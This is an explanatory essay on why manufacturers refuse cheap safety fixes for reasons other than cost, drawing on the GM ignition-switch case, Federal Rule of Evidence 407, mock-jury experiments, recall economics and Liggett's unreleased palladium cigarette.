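# Why firms resist cheap safety fixes for reasons other than cost

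## What it means to refuse a cheap fix for reasons other than cost

A cheap safety fix is a change to a product that reduces harm and costs little compared with either the harm it prevents or the price of the product. A stiffer spring in a switch or a line of warning text on a box can be one. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, the economist Viscusi explains why, in theory, firms make such changes. Injured customers win damages, which raise the cost of selling an unsafe product, so the firm keeps adding safety until the next improvement would cost more than it saves. Viscusi doubts that American courts produce this result, because awards are often very large and hard to predict. Still, a fix that costs very little should easily save more than it costs, and firms sometimes refuse one anyway. Four explanations other than the price of the fix come up in disputes of this kind.

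### The four motives

Fear of admission is a firm's reluctance to make a fix because someone may use it to show that products already sold were defective. Similarly, a landlord might not fix a loose stair rail because the tenant who fell last month could use the repair as evidence in court. Rules of evidence limit this use of repairs but don't rule it out completely.

In *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, Castaing (1994), an engineering executive in the car industry, imagined an engineer who proposes antilock brakes that pulse 20 times a second instead of five and are also cheaper to build. In a lawsuit over the brakes then in production, her proposal becomes proof that the company knew they were deficient. Castaing was arguing against the liability law of his day, and he made the example up, so it is poor evidence of how often this happens. But it does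 separate the fear of liability from the price of the fix, because the new brake costs less than the old one.

Fear of precedent means being reluctant to accept a fix because it may make further regulation more likely. For example, a homeowner might refuse the neighbours' request to fence a garden pond because they may ask for its removal next year.

A firm loses design control when a regulator, an outside evaluator or a patent holder gets to make decisions about its product. A restaurant owner, for example, might turn down a free allergy check because the inspector would have a say in the menu. Patents raise the same worry, as they did in the dispute over table saws that stop on contact with skin.

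A firm is reluctant to admit hazards when it avoids a fix or warning because buyers would infer that the product is dangerous and sales would suffer. For example, a hotel keeps non-slip mats out of its bathrooms because guests might conclude that the floors are slippery. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, by the law professors Polinsky and Shavell, explains that buyers who think a product is risky avoid it or pay less for it, while a reputation for safety can raise sales. A fix can therefore raise or lower sales, depending on whether buyers take it to mean that the new model is safe or that the product was dangerous all along.

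One fix can set off several of these motives at once. A new warning label may alarm shoppers and also help a plaintiff.

### The decision as a comparison

A firm deciding on a fix has two possible gains:

- F, the future claims it avoids because fewer people get hurt
- S, any extra sales of a safer product

Against them stand five possible losses:

- C, the cost of making the fix
- A, added past liability, meaning the increase in what the firm may have to pay for injuries caused by units it sold before the fix
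- R, the expected burden of further regulation, which is the added chance of new rules multiplied by what they would cost
- D, the value the firm puts on the design control it gives up
- H, sales lost because the fix reveals the hazard

The firm gains by making the fix when

F + S > C + A + R + D + H.

It refuses for reasons other than cost when the gain exceeds the cost of the fix but not the whole sum:

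C < F + S ≤ C + A + R + D + H.

Suppose a firm sells a million heaters a year and could add a cut-off switch for $1 each, so C is $1 million. The switch would save $4 million in future claims and bring in $1 million from extra sales. On cost alone, the firm would add the switch, because it would gain $5 million for $1 million. But the firm also expects 1,000 injury claims from heaters it has already sold, worth $200,000 each on average, and its lawyers think the new switch would raise each claimant's chance of winning by three percentage points. That makes A equal to 1,000 × 0.03 × $200,000, or $6 million. The total loss from adding the switch is now $7 million, which exceeds the $5 million gain, so the firm refuses.

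Suppose a supplier then offers the switch for free. The losses fall to $6 million, which is still more than the gain, so the firm still refuses. "Reasons other than cost" means reasons other than the cost of making the fix. Most of these reasons are still about money, since damages, compliance bills and lost sales all end up in the accounts. Only the wish to keep control of a design is partly about something else. The distinction matters because a subsidy or a cheaper component reduces C but leaves the other four terms unchanged. Reducing those takes different measures, such as a rule that prevents the fix from being used as evidence in court, or a rule that makes every competitor print the same warning.

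A lower price can still change the outcome when the other terms are smaller. If the lawyers estimate the rise at 2.25 points, A is $4.5 million, and the firm refuses the switch at $1 but accepts it below 50 cents. The fear of admission is the same at either price, but at the lower one it is no longer enough to make the firm refuse.

A firm's past liability also grows with the number of units it has sold, while the cost of the fix grows with the number it has yet to sell. Other things equal, a company with decades of old products in use should therefore resist a redesign more than a newcomer with none.

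A firm can also refuse a cheap fix on cost alone. "Cheap" is defined relative to all the harm a fix prevents, but the firm counts only the part it expects to pay for. If its staff fail to see the harm, that part, F, is close to zero, and even a one-dollar part looks like a waste of money.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

This appears to have happened at General Motors (GM) in 2005. The company had fitted the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key out of the "Run" position, which shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and could disable the airbags. By 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have played a part. These facts come from a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), which GM accepted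 as true when it settled with federal prosecutors.

The remedies were cheap. A new key head with a round hole instead of a slot would have given a hanging key ring less leverage and cost less than a dollar a car. Another remedy was a switch with a stronger spring and a longer plunger. According to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), a trade-press reading of GM files that a congressional committee released, the switch change added 90 cents a car in parts and about $400,000 in tooling. That comes to about $1 million for 710,000 cars, roughly the number of Cobalts and sister models from 2005 to 2007.

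GM engineers opened an inquiry in November 2004 and closed it in March 2005 without action. They rejected both kinds of remedy as not "an acceptable business case", saying each would take too long, cost too much and only partly solve the problem. At an April 2014 U.S. House hearing, a member of Congress quoted a blunter reason from GM's records, that "tooling cost and piece prices are too high". In May 2005 a quality manager opened a second inquiry, noting that GM was having to buy back Cobalts. The engineers agreed to change the key head on new 2007 cars, then dropped the idea. GM relied on notices to dealers instead. The first, in February 2005, told them to have customers take unneeded items off their key chains (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). A later bulletin offered a plastic insert for the key to customers who complained, but only about 430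 people received one.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate, and he and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. In his *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) to a Senate subcommittee, he said that the engineers had not classed a stall on the road as a safety problem and had not understood that turning the key also disabled the airbags. They therefore debated the fixes, even one costing a dollar, as they would fixes for a rattle or a sticky door, by asking whether each was worth its price. Valukas was working for GM, which is a reason for caution, but the prosecutors' statement gives much the same account. It also records a dissenter, the performance manager for the Cobalt, who thought that losing power steering and brakes could be dangerous and wanted a remedy regardless of cost.

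So the price of the part alone is weak evidence of motive. In the comparison, the engineers estimated the gain to be so low that C alone outweighed it.

GM also had motives other than cost, which show up in how staff described the defect. The 2005 bulletin to dealers left out the word "stall", which the February notice had used. The manager who controlled the wording ordered the omission to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In training slides from January 2008, GM advised engineers to avoid a long list of words, among them "defect", "dangerous" and "safety", and to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defective". The regulator attached the slides to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the settlement in which GM admitted reporting the defect late and agreed to a $35 million penalty. The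 same training document warned that "defect" "can be regarded as a legal admission", according to Design Engineering's *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn’t use*.

The slides' advice on wording reflects a fear of making admissions in writing, or something very close to it. Part of the advice may be innocent, since "visible crack 25mm long" is more useful to an engineer than "failed". But NHTSA's acting head, Friedman (2014), said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* that the materials discouraged words that engineers need when they report a suspected problem. The slides concern vocabulary and date from three years after GM turned down a spring in 2005, so they cannot show why it did so.

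The later delay looks different. By the spring of 2012 some GM staff knew that the switch could disable airbags, yet the company waited until February 2014 to start a recall. Prosecutors charged that engineers and executives feared harm to the business and wanted answers ready for regulators, reporters and customers before saying anything. The fix had also become more expensive. GM's slides, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), put the cost of repairing about 710,000 cars at $14.2 million with key inserts or $37.7 million with new switches, which is $20 to $53 a car. A part that costs a dollar on the assembly line costs far more once the car is on the road, so the comparison needs separate figures for new products and old ones. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers had warned that it might owe punitive damages for leaving the problem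 alone for so long, so a firm that knows about a hazard can add to its past liability by refusing a fix as well as by making one.

### What counts as evidence of motive

The best evidence of a firm's reasons is an internal document written while the decision was still open. The 2005 engineering record is one such document, and it points to cost. GM's training slides reproduce one from another carmaker that points to a different reason. In 1999, a safety manager at DaimlerChrysler assessed a survey that NHTSA wanted on vehicles slipping from park into reverse. He listed as a "significant risk" that the survey could lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". The memo concerns a survey rather than a fix, but it states the worry explicitly.

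In the same slides, GM told staff to imagine their words in a major newspaper. People who write with that in mind will leave lawsuits out of their memos, so a file with no mention of liability is only weak evidence that nobody was thinking about it.

Sworn testimony comes next. Witnesses risk punishment for lying and lawyers can cross-examine them, but they usually speak years later and often have something to protect. In a lawsuit by the family of a driver who died in a Cobalt, the engineer responsible for the switch testified that he knew of no change to the parts that hold the key in place, but GM's files showed that he had signed off on that change in 2006.

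A third kind of evidence is what a firm does once the suspected obstacle has gone. If managers refuse a fix because a court might hear about it, they should become more willing to make it when the law keeps it out of court. This test doesn't rely on anyone's honesty, but it requires that nothing else changed at the same time, which is rare, and the motive still has to be inferred. The 2006 switch shows the difficulty. The engineer approved the better part in April 2006, about a year after GM had rejected it on cost, with no sign that it had become cheaper, and GM began fitting it to new cars around late 2006. The same redesign included an unrelated electrical upgrade, so the two changes may have shared some of the expense. The engineer had also received many complaints from colleagues. He kept the old part number, which hid the change from GM's own investigators for years. Someone afraid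 of an admission might do that, but no document gives his reason.

Public statements are weaker evidence, because speakers choose them for an audience. In 2014, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost (DBusiness, *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*). But a year later, a federal inspector general said GM had turned down the better key "because of the cost" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). Both speakers simplified the engineers' decision, which was based partly on cost but also on the belief that safety was not at stake.

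Accusations by opponents rank last as evidence because critics seldom have the company's files and are arguing for one side, but they can still show where to look. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed Valukas's finding that GM staff did not regard stalling as a safety issue, and cited a 1976 federal court ruling in a case against GM. The prosecutors' statement lends the objection some support. During 2005, GM employees met NHTSA officials to persuade them that stalling was not necessarily a safety defect, so at least some people in the company knew that the regulator might disagree.

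## Whether a fix can be used in court against older products

A firm's fear that a fix will be taken as an admission of fault is reasonable only if an injured customer can tell a jury about the fix. In US federal courts, that depends on Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers "subsequent remedial measures". These are repairs, redesigns, new warnings and other changes made after an injury that would have made it less likely. The rule bars evidence of them for some purposes and allows it for others, and a firm often can't tell in advance which purposes will matter at trial.

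### How Rule 407 works

Suppose a heater burns a customer, the maker then adds a cut-off switch, and the customer sues. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if the switch would have made the burn less likely, the customer can't use the change to prove that the maker was negligent or otherwise at fault, that the heater or its design was defective, or that the heater needed a warning.

The judge may still admit the switch for another purpose, such as impeachment, which means attacking a witness's credibility. If the maker's engineer testifies that nobody could have made the heater safer, the customer's lawyer may be able to bring up the switch in reply. The customer can also use it to prove ownership, control or feasibility (whether a precaution was possible), but only if the maker disputes the point. The committee that drafted the rule cited two cases in its notes. In one, a road contractor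 put up warning signs after an accident, and the court let the plaintiff mention them to show that the contractor controlled that stretch of road. In the other, which followed a plane crash, the court admitted Boeing's later redesign of an alternator shaft to show that a safer design had been feasible.

A judge can also exclude evidence that Rule 407 permits if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. Otherwise the jury hears it, often with an instruction on how to use it. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Guide to Evidence Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026) advises the state's judges to give such an instruction whenever a party asks. Jurors would have to treat the switch as evidence that a switch was possible, but not that the maker was at fault for leaving it out.

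### From railway tracks to product defects

The rule goes back to an English case of 1869, in which a railway company had improved its tracks after an accident. The judge, Baron Bramwell, refused to treat the improvement as proof of fault, rejecting the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". Wadsworth's *Forma Scientific v. Biosera and the Admissibility of Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* quotes a similar argument from 1892 about an owner who leaves a drop unfenced for a hundred years and fences it when somebody finally falls. On that argument, the fence may show only that the owner is humane and has learned something.

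American courts took up the principle, and Congress enacted it as Rule 407 in 1975. The drafting committee repeated Bramwell's point but conceded that it wasn't enough to justify the rule, since a repair can still be some evidence of fault. The committee gave more weight to the policy that the law should encourage people to make things safer, or at least not discourage them by making them fear that a repair will be treated as an admission.

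The 1975 version of the rule covered only "negligence or culpable conduct". By then, many people who sued manufacturers relied on strict liability, which requires a plaintiff to prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. It was unclear whether the rule applied to such claims, and California's Supreme Court had just decided that the state's own version did not apply to them.

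That case began in November 1964, when an International Harvester Scout, a light off-road vehicle, plunged 500 feet into a canyon near Mojave. Darrell Ault, a passenger, was seriously injured. He argued that the aluminium gear box had broken from metal fatigue and sent the vehicle off the road, while the company said the box broke on impact. In 1967 the company switched to malleable iron gear boxes. The first jury couldn't agree. The second heard about the iron gear boxes and awarded Ault $700,000.

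In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the court upheld the award. Justice Mosk wrote that it is "manifestly unrealistic" to suggest that a company making tens of thousands of units would forgo an improvement, and risk countless new lawsuits, just to keep evidence of the change out of one trial. A homeowner might leave a broken stair unrepaired for that reason, but a mass producer would risk too much by doing the same. On this view, excluding the evidence protects manufacturers from paying damages without making anyone safer.

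Justice Clark dissented. He pointed out that carmakers change hundreds of details every year, often to save money or improve sales, so a change is weak evidence that the old part was defective. A jury that hears about only one of these changes may treat it as a confession. Clark also doubted that the rule encouraged repairs, because it had so many exceptions that nobody planning a repair could know whether a court would later admit evidence of it. Neither judge thought that excluding the evidence did much to change what manufacturers do.

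Federal law took the opposite approach in 1997, when an amendment extended Rule 407 to defects in a product or its design and to missing warnings. Most federal appeals courts already took that view. The states remained divided. Wadsworth, writing soon afterwards, counted 16 states whose courts admitted the evidence in product cases and eight whose courts excluded it. The balance may have shifted since then, but Massachusetts still limits its rule to negligence and culpable conduct, while Minnesota, according to comments published by its legislature, has rejected the *Ault* decision. A company that sells the same heater in all fifty states therefore can't know which rule will apply to its new switch.

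### Fixes that come before the injury

In Rule 407, "subsequent" means after the injury, not after the sale. If a firm sells a heater in 2020, adds a switch to new models in 2022 and an old heater burns someone in 2023, the rule's protection for repairs doesn't cover the switch. The committee states this explicitly in its notes to the 1997 amendment, citing a case against General Motors. The judge can still exclude evidence of the switch as unfairly prejudicial.

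This is a large gap for any firm whose products last for years. If a 2005 Cobalt with GM's old ignition switch had crashed in 2010, GM would have introduced the better switch years before the injury, so Rule 407 wouldn't have kept evidence of it from a federal jury. The gap may matter less for an online service such as a chatbot, because a company that changes the service after a lawsuit can usually update it for every user at once.

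Courts also disagree about whether the motive for a fix matters. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) compares two rulings. Denise Chlopek lost most of a toe after using a cooling device continuously following foot surgery, and the maker later changed the label to warn against such use. She argued that the change had nothing to do with her injury. In 2007 a federal appeals court excluded the new label anyway, because the maker's reasons for a change were irrelevant under the text of the rule. In a 2021 case about hernia mesh, a federal trial judge in Ohio held that the rule requires some causal link between the injury and the later measure. Without one, he reasoned, the rule could cover a change made ten years later for unrelated reasons. McQuillan prefers the Ohio reading, which fits the purpose of the rule but protects fewer fixes.

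*Who Knew?* (Boyko and Vacca, 2007) examines warnings added after an injury but before the maker has heard of it. A worker may breathe in a toxic substance a decade or more before a doctor finds the disease, and the maker may add a warning in the meantime. The text of the rule seems to exclude evidence of that warning, yet the maker can hardly have feared a claim it didn't know about. An Arizona court has answered that such a firm may still fear claimants it has never heard of, which seems right for a company with many customers.

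A fix that a regulator orders may get less protection than a voluntary one. *Required Remedial Measures*, from Carolina Academic Press, explains that some courts don't apply Rule 407 to required measures, because a firm with no choice needs no encouragement to take them. But a fix made under orders is also weaker evidence of fault than a voluntary one, so a judge may still exclude it.

The reports and memos behind a fix can be easier to use in court than the fix itself. McQuillan cites a federal appeals court that declined to treat a report written after an air crash in Bali as a remedial measure. Massachusetts courts, by contrast, have extended their rule on remedial measures to a defendant's investigation of an accident. An engineer who writes a candid memo recommending a redesign therefore can't assume that the rule will cover the memo.

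### Why feasibility comes up in design cases

In a design dispute, the jury usually has to compare the product with a safer alternative. Taylor, in *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*, describes the usual test, in which the court weighs a design's risks against its usefulness by asking whether a safer version was available and whether the extra safety would have justified its cost. A maker's natural defence is that no better design was practical at the time. That argument puts feasibility in dispute, so the plaintiff can introduce the redesign as proof that the company later managed to make a better one.

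The maker can avoid this by conceding that the safer design was feasible, because the plaintiff then doesn't need the redesign to prove it. The drafting committee expected defendants to do so. But a heater company that admits it could have fitted the switch all along is left arguing that the switch wasn't worth having, which is hard to do when the plaintiff has been burned.

Testimony can also accidentally make evidence of a later fix admissible. Harvard's *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a set of notes for an evidence course, describes a lawsuit over an attack. The defendants testified that safety chains and peepholes would have given a false sense of security, but they had installed both after the attack. The plaintiff could use the installation to show that the devices were feasible and to challenge the defendants' credibility.

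Christopher Mueller and Laird Kirkpatrick, who wrote a standard treatise on federal evidence, conclude that courts will often admit evidence of later fixes unless the defendant practically concedes the points the evidence could prove. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber 2005) quotes them at length. Like Mosk, they argue that this uncertainty seldom stops a mass producer from making a fix. A firm that leaves a known hazard alone will face more claims from future buyers, perhaps with punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish), and its reputation will suffer. They add that a fix early in a production run is especially likely to pay for itself, since it prevents many injuries and helps only a few earlier buyers with their claims.

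### When the fix pays for itself

Suppose a fix costs $1 million a year and saves $5 million a year in future claims. The firm also faces 200 pending claims of $1 million each. Its lawyers think the fix would raise each plaintiff's chance of winning from 30% to 35%, after allowing for the chance that the judge excludes evidence of the fix. The fix would then add $10 million to the expected cost of the pending claims, raising it from $60 million to $70 million.

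| Years of production after the fix | Future claims avoided | Cost of the fix | Added past liability | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $1 million | $10 million | −$6 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $2 million | $10 million | −$2 million |
| 3 | $15 million | $3 million | $10 million | +$2 million |

The firm breaks even after two and a half years, because the $10 million is a one-off loss and the net saving of $4 million comes every year. (The table ignores interest and the time that claims take to reach court.) In general, a fix pays once

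years × (yearly saving − yearly cost) > pending claims × average award × rise in the chance of losing.

Mueller and Kirkpatrick are therefore right about most products that will be sold for a long time, and they are also right about timing. With only 20 pending claims, the added past liability would be $1 million, and the fix would pay for itself in three months. With 1,000 claims, it would take twelve and a half years. Even in the original example, a firm that plans to drop the product next year, or a manager whose bonus depends on this year's accounts, has a reason to refuse the fix.

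Suppose the fix would raise the plaintiffs' chance of winning by ten points if courts always admitted it as evidence, but by only five under Rule 407. Without the rule, the fix would add $20 million in liability for older products, and the firm would need five years to break even. With the rule, both figures are halved. The rule therefore changes the decision only for a firm that expects to go on selling the product for between two and a half and five years. With or without the rule, a firm that expects to stop sooner refuses the fix and one that expects to continue longer makes it.

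Old units still in use make the fix less attractive because they will injure people after the redesign, when Rule 407 no longer applies. If the firm expects 100 more claims from these injuries, and the redesign raises those plaintiffs' chances by five points as well, it loses another $5 million and needs three years and nine months to break even.

On the same figures, the firm also has a reason to wait. If all 200 cases will be over within a year, delaying the fix until then costs $4 million in lost savings and avoids $10 million in added liability. The firm comes out $6 million ahead, but more customers get hurt in the meantime. A single $6 million punitive award for knowingly waiting would cancel the gain. The threat of punitive damages may therefore be the most important part of Mueller and Kirkpatrick's argument, but it depends on whether plaintiffs can prove what the firm knew.

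### What jurors do with the evidence

Five percentage points is an invented figure, and the real effect depends on how juries react. Bernard Chao, a law professor at the University of Denver, and his student Kylie Santos tested jurors' reactions in two experiments. They recruited more than 1,700 mock jurors online and paid them a few dollars each. The jurors watched a narrated video of about 15 minutes in which lawyers for both sides argued a case and a judge explained the law.

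In one experiment, a tenant fell down a steep staircase and sued her landlord, who later added a landing. In the other, a man hurt while snowboarding sued the board's maker, which later released a safer design. Only some jurors heard about the later change. Of those, some also received a short instruction to use the evidence for one purpose only, and others received a longer version that explained why.

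In *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, Chao and Santos (2019) found that plaintiffs won significantly more often in both the staircase and snowboard cases when jurors knew about the change, though the effect was smaller for the snowboard. The judge's longer instruction reduced the effect in the staircase case but didn't remove it. The short instruction made no significant difference in either case, so a firm can't count on one to stop the evidence from helping the plaintiff.

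More surprisingly, average damages in the snowboard case fell from $310,000 to $259,000 when jurors heard about the redesign, Chao reports in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures*. Contributory negligence, meaning fault on the plaintiff's own side, rose from 31% to 46%. Neither change was statistically significant at the usual .05 level (p = .076 and .11), but net damages, which combine the two, did fall significantly (p = .04). Chao suggests that jurors thought better of a company that had improved its product. Because plaintiffs won more often but received less, the expected value of the case didn't change significantly.

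In the worked example, an effect of this size would eliminate the added past liability, and the firm could make the fix at once. The snowboard awards fell by about 16% before any reduction for the plaintiff's own fault. If the firm's average award fell by the same share, from $1 million to about $835,000, a 35% chance of losing would cost it slightly less per claim than a 30% chance did before.

The staircase experiment showed no significant effect on damages, and it used a short video, which is very different from a real trial with angry witnesses and company memos. It is safer to conclude that a fix makes a firm more likely to lose, and that lawyers who consider only this risk may overestimate how much the fix will cost the firm.

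### Recalls and ignorance

A fix can also prompt new claims, which Rule 407 does not prevent. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) models this problem for recalls, in which a firm withdraws a product already on the market. A well-publicised redesign could have a similar but weaker effect.

In the model, a firm learns privately that its product may be harmful and must decide whether to keep selling it. Buyers who get hurt often can't tell whether the product was the cause. A heart attack, for example, may come from a drug or a bad diet. A recall gives them and their lawyers reason to suspect the product. Ben-Shahar assumes that after a recall, every past buyer who has suffered the harm sues and wins, including those who would have suffered it without the product.

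Suppose each unit is worth $35 to the buyer, who pays that price. The product has a 50% chance of being harmful. If it is, the average buyer suffers $100 of harm, 80% of it caused by the product. Continued sales would therefore cause expected harm of 0.5 × 0.8 × $100, or $40 a unit, which is more than the product is worth, so the firm should recall it.

Now suppose the firm has already sold as many units as it still expects to sell. If it keeps selling, each future unit brings in $35 but adds $40 in expected liability. The firm also expects $40 in liability for each past unit, so it loses $45 for each pair of past and future units. A recall brings in nothing and raises the liability for each past unit to $50, because all the buyers with the harm now sue, so the firm loses less by continuing to sell. Without the extra claims, a recall would have cost $40 and the firm would have chosen it.

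Using *V* for the product's value, *q* for the chance that it is harmful, *H* for the harm, π for the share of harm that the product causes and α for past sales as a multiple of future sales, the firm recalls only if

*V* < *qH*[π − α(1 − π)].

A recall would be socially desirable whenever *V* < *qH*π. The gap between this threshold and the firm's grows with past sales. If the firm in the example had sold four times as many units as it still expected to sell, the bracket would equal zero and the firm would never recall the product, however little it was worth.

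The firm also does too little research. In the example, it would pay at most $12.50 per future unit for a study that settled whether the product was harmful, although the study would be worth $17.50 to society. Ben-Shahar proposes reducing what firms owe after a recall, because raising liability across the board would make the delay worse.

His real cases show a rush of claims after a recall more clearly than a delay before one. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it in 2001, and close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year. Yet Bayer did recall the drug, and Merck recalled the painkiller Vioxx in 2004. The model also assumes that courts can't find out what the firm knew, which the GM investigations showed isn't always true. A firm that expects its files to come out has a stronger reason to recall early than the model allows.

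A firm also has a reason not to research its products' dangers. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), which Givelber quotes, Wendy Wagner argues that the law rewards makers of toxic products for not studying them. A plaintiff has to prove that the product caused the illness. Neither plaintiffs nor government programmes are likely to do the research, so a company that does none can usually avoid liability, while one that investigates may produce the evidence a plaintiff needs to win. Taylor makes a similar point about punitive damages, which in many courts require proof that the firm knew of the danger. He proposes letting firms keep their safety tests confidential when plaintiffs seek such damages.

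Wagner's argument applies best to illnesses that appear years later and have several possible causes. It is weaker for a gear box or a staircase, where the injury is immediate and anyone can examine the broken part. Where the argument applies, a firm may never get as far as refusing a fix, because nobody has done the work that would show one was needed.

### Evidence that the rule changes what firms do

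There is little direct evidence either way. According to the notes in Harvard's *The Exploding Pinto*, there are no data to test the assumption behind Rule 407 that people put off repairs when a court might hear about them. The notes add that most individuals have probably never heard of the rule, and that the threat of future lawsuits may be enough to make a large manufacturer act without it. But critics of the assumption have no data either. Givelber, reviewing claims that liability makes firms less safe, calls direct evidence of such effects elusive. These claims include reports, drawing on Castaing, the car executive who gave the hypothetical example of antilock brakes, that car engineers hesitate to improve designs quickly for fear of discrediting older ones.

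Comparing states is a poor way to test how these rules affect manufacturers, because manufacturers usually sell the same design across the country, so no single state's rule determines what they do. The 1997 amendment isn't much better as a test, because most federal appeals courts were already excluding the evidence in product cases.

Mock trials can show how jurors respond to a fix, but finding out whether a company withheld one requires its internal documents, which rarely become public. Cigarette makers' documents did become public, including some of the legal advice the companies received about safer cigarettes.

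## Liggett's palladium cigarette

During the 1970s Liggett & Myers, an American cigarette maker later known as Liggett Group, developed a cigarette whose tar caused far fewer tumours in mice than ordinary tar. The company stockpiled the palladium it needed for production but never put the cigarette on sale. Its lawyers had opposed the launch because they expected smokers who sued over Liggett's older brands to use the new one as evidence. This is unusually direct evidence of fear of admission. But other cigarette makers had the same fear and, by some accounts, threatened Liggett, so it is harder to say whose fear stopped the launch.

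### What the mouse tests found

In 1953 researchers announced that they had caused cancer in mice by painting their skin with tar from cigarette smoke. Most of the industry dismissed the result as irrelevant to human lungs. Liggett secretly hired a consulting firm, Arthur D. Little, to repeat the experiment, and the firm confirmed the result. According to a 1954 memo cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette* (1998), the aim was to change cigarettes if they turned out to cause cancer. James Mold, a chemist who joined Liggett in 1955, worked on the problem for about 25 years.

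The team tested more than 200 additives. A trace of palladium, a metal used in catalytic converters, worked best when combined with magnesium nitrate. The two additives changed the reactions in the burning tip and destroyed many of the tobacco's polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, some of which are known to cause cancer. Liggett called the work Project XA.

The results appear in *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact*, which the U.S. Department of Justice filed in 2003 in a racketeering case against the industry. This detailed but one-sided account of the evidence reports that by 1976, tar from the XA produced 85 to 88% fewer tumours on mouse skin than ordinary tar, and 77 to 100% fewer cancerous ones. Liggett also ran long inhalation studies on animals to check whether the palladium itself did any harm, and found none.

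Nobody ever showed that the XA was safer for people. Tar on a mouse's back is a rough stand-in for smoke in a human lung, and the additives did nothing about heart disease or emphysema. Because Liggett never sold the cigarette, nobody could follow its smokers to see whether fewer of them fell ill. Low-tar brands also looked safer in machine tests, but people inhaled harder to get their nicotine and lost whatever benefit there was. Liggett's president, K. V. Dey, even testified that the project had only ever aimed at a cigarette less harmful to mice. That is hard to believe of a project that took twelve years and $15 million, but Liggett denied that smoking caused cancer in humans, and Dey could hardly have given another reason without contradicting that position.

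The cost of the XA is also uncertain. Liggett hoped to win 2% of the market, or about 12 billion cigarettes a year. The $15 million comes to 2.5 cents a pack when spread over one year of such sales. But Liggett had already spent that money by the late 1970s, so the decision whether to launch should have depended on what each new pack would cost to make. The Justice Department's account of the project doesn't include that figure. R.J. Reynolds, a larger rival that tried putting palladium in a filter, held that commercial use would exhaust the world's supply within a year. Mold replied that supply would not have been a problem. Givelber, the law professor who studied the industry's files, quotes a memo in which Reynolds's own lawyers said that carmakers' use of palladium seemed to prove Mold right.

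Liggett bought large stocks of palladium. When one truckload reached its factory in Durham, North Carolina, during a strike, staff drove the drums by night to the home of the company's patent lawyer, J. Bowen Ross, and rolled them into his basement. A company is unlikely to do this for a product it can't afford to make, so price probably didn't stop the XA. But without a cost per pack, we can't be sure that it was a cheap safety fix.

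### When Liggett gave up

Accounts of the project disagree about when it ended. Givelber gives both 1978 and 1979, and the Justice Department writes of a cancellation after 1980. The dated events in the record suggest a gradual end:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1968 | Arthur D. Little begins the research that becomes Project XA |
| 1977 | Liggett obtains its first patent; its tobacco division's top lawyer writes a memo against the launch |
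| October 1978 | Liggett cancels a press conference about the results |
| January 1979 | The project is due to go before Liggett's board |
| Spring 1979 | Liggett is trying to sell its palladium |
| 1980 | Staff offer the cigarette to European manufacturers |
| 1983–84 | Ross's notes of project meetings end; the last signs of activity appear in company files |

Liggett had therefore abandoned, or nearly abandoned, the American launch by the spring of 1979, but it pursued the idea abroad for a few more years. It planned to license the XA to foreign companies and bring it home if it succeeded. Mold, Ross and another colleague pitched it in France, Austria, Germany and Russia, but no company licensed it. Mold told the Los Angeles Times that the prospective buyers had asked the obvious question of why Liggett wasn't making such a good product itself.

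### The fear inside Liggett

The best evidence of Liggett's own reasons is a memo written in 1977, while the decision was still open. Joseph Greer, general counsel of the tobacco division, noted that Liggett had always told courts that tests on mouse skin meant nothing. If it launched a brand whose whole advantage rested on those tests, he wrote, it would be "taking enormous risks" in civil lawsuits and government actions. This went further than the worry about gear boxes, because the XA would also have undercut the company's main argument, that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful at all.

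Ross recorded the same reason in his handwritten notes, which cover more than 100 meetings between 1976 and 1983. He wrote that the XA could increase "potential [liability] for existing products". But he also noted that if Liggett withheld the cigarette, someone might accuse the company of conspiracy or of keeping a valuable invention from the public.

Mold testified in a 1988 deposition for a New Jersey lawsuit. SourceWatch's online encyclopedia entry *James D. Mold* quotes him as saying that managers felt the cigarette "would seriously indict them for having sold other types of cigarettes". He also described a fear that smokers would ask why Liggett hadn't produced it sooner. Mold had spent most of his career on the project and had reason to resent the people who ended it, but his account agrees with a memo Greer wrote eleven years earlier.

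Greer's actions also suggest that manufacturing cost wasn't the only concern. In October 1978, Mold and a colleague from Arthur D. Little were in Buenos Aires for an international cancer congress. Liggett couldn't easily advertise health benefits without trouble from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, so the two men hoped that the scientific press would spread the news. Greer telephoned and told them to cancel their press conference. Ross said that Greer also ordered staff to miss the deadline for paying a small patent fee, and gave way only when Ross warned that shareholders might sue over the wasted asset. According to the Justice Department, the patent application contained the results of the animal tests, which Greer didn't want made public. A company worried about manufacturing costs has no reason to skip a small fee on a patent that it could sell or license.

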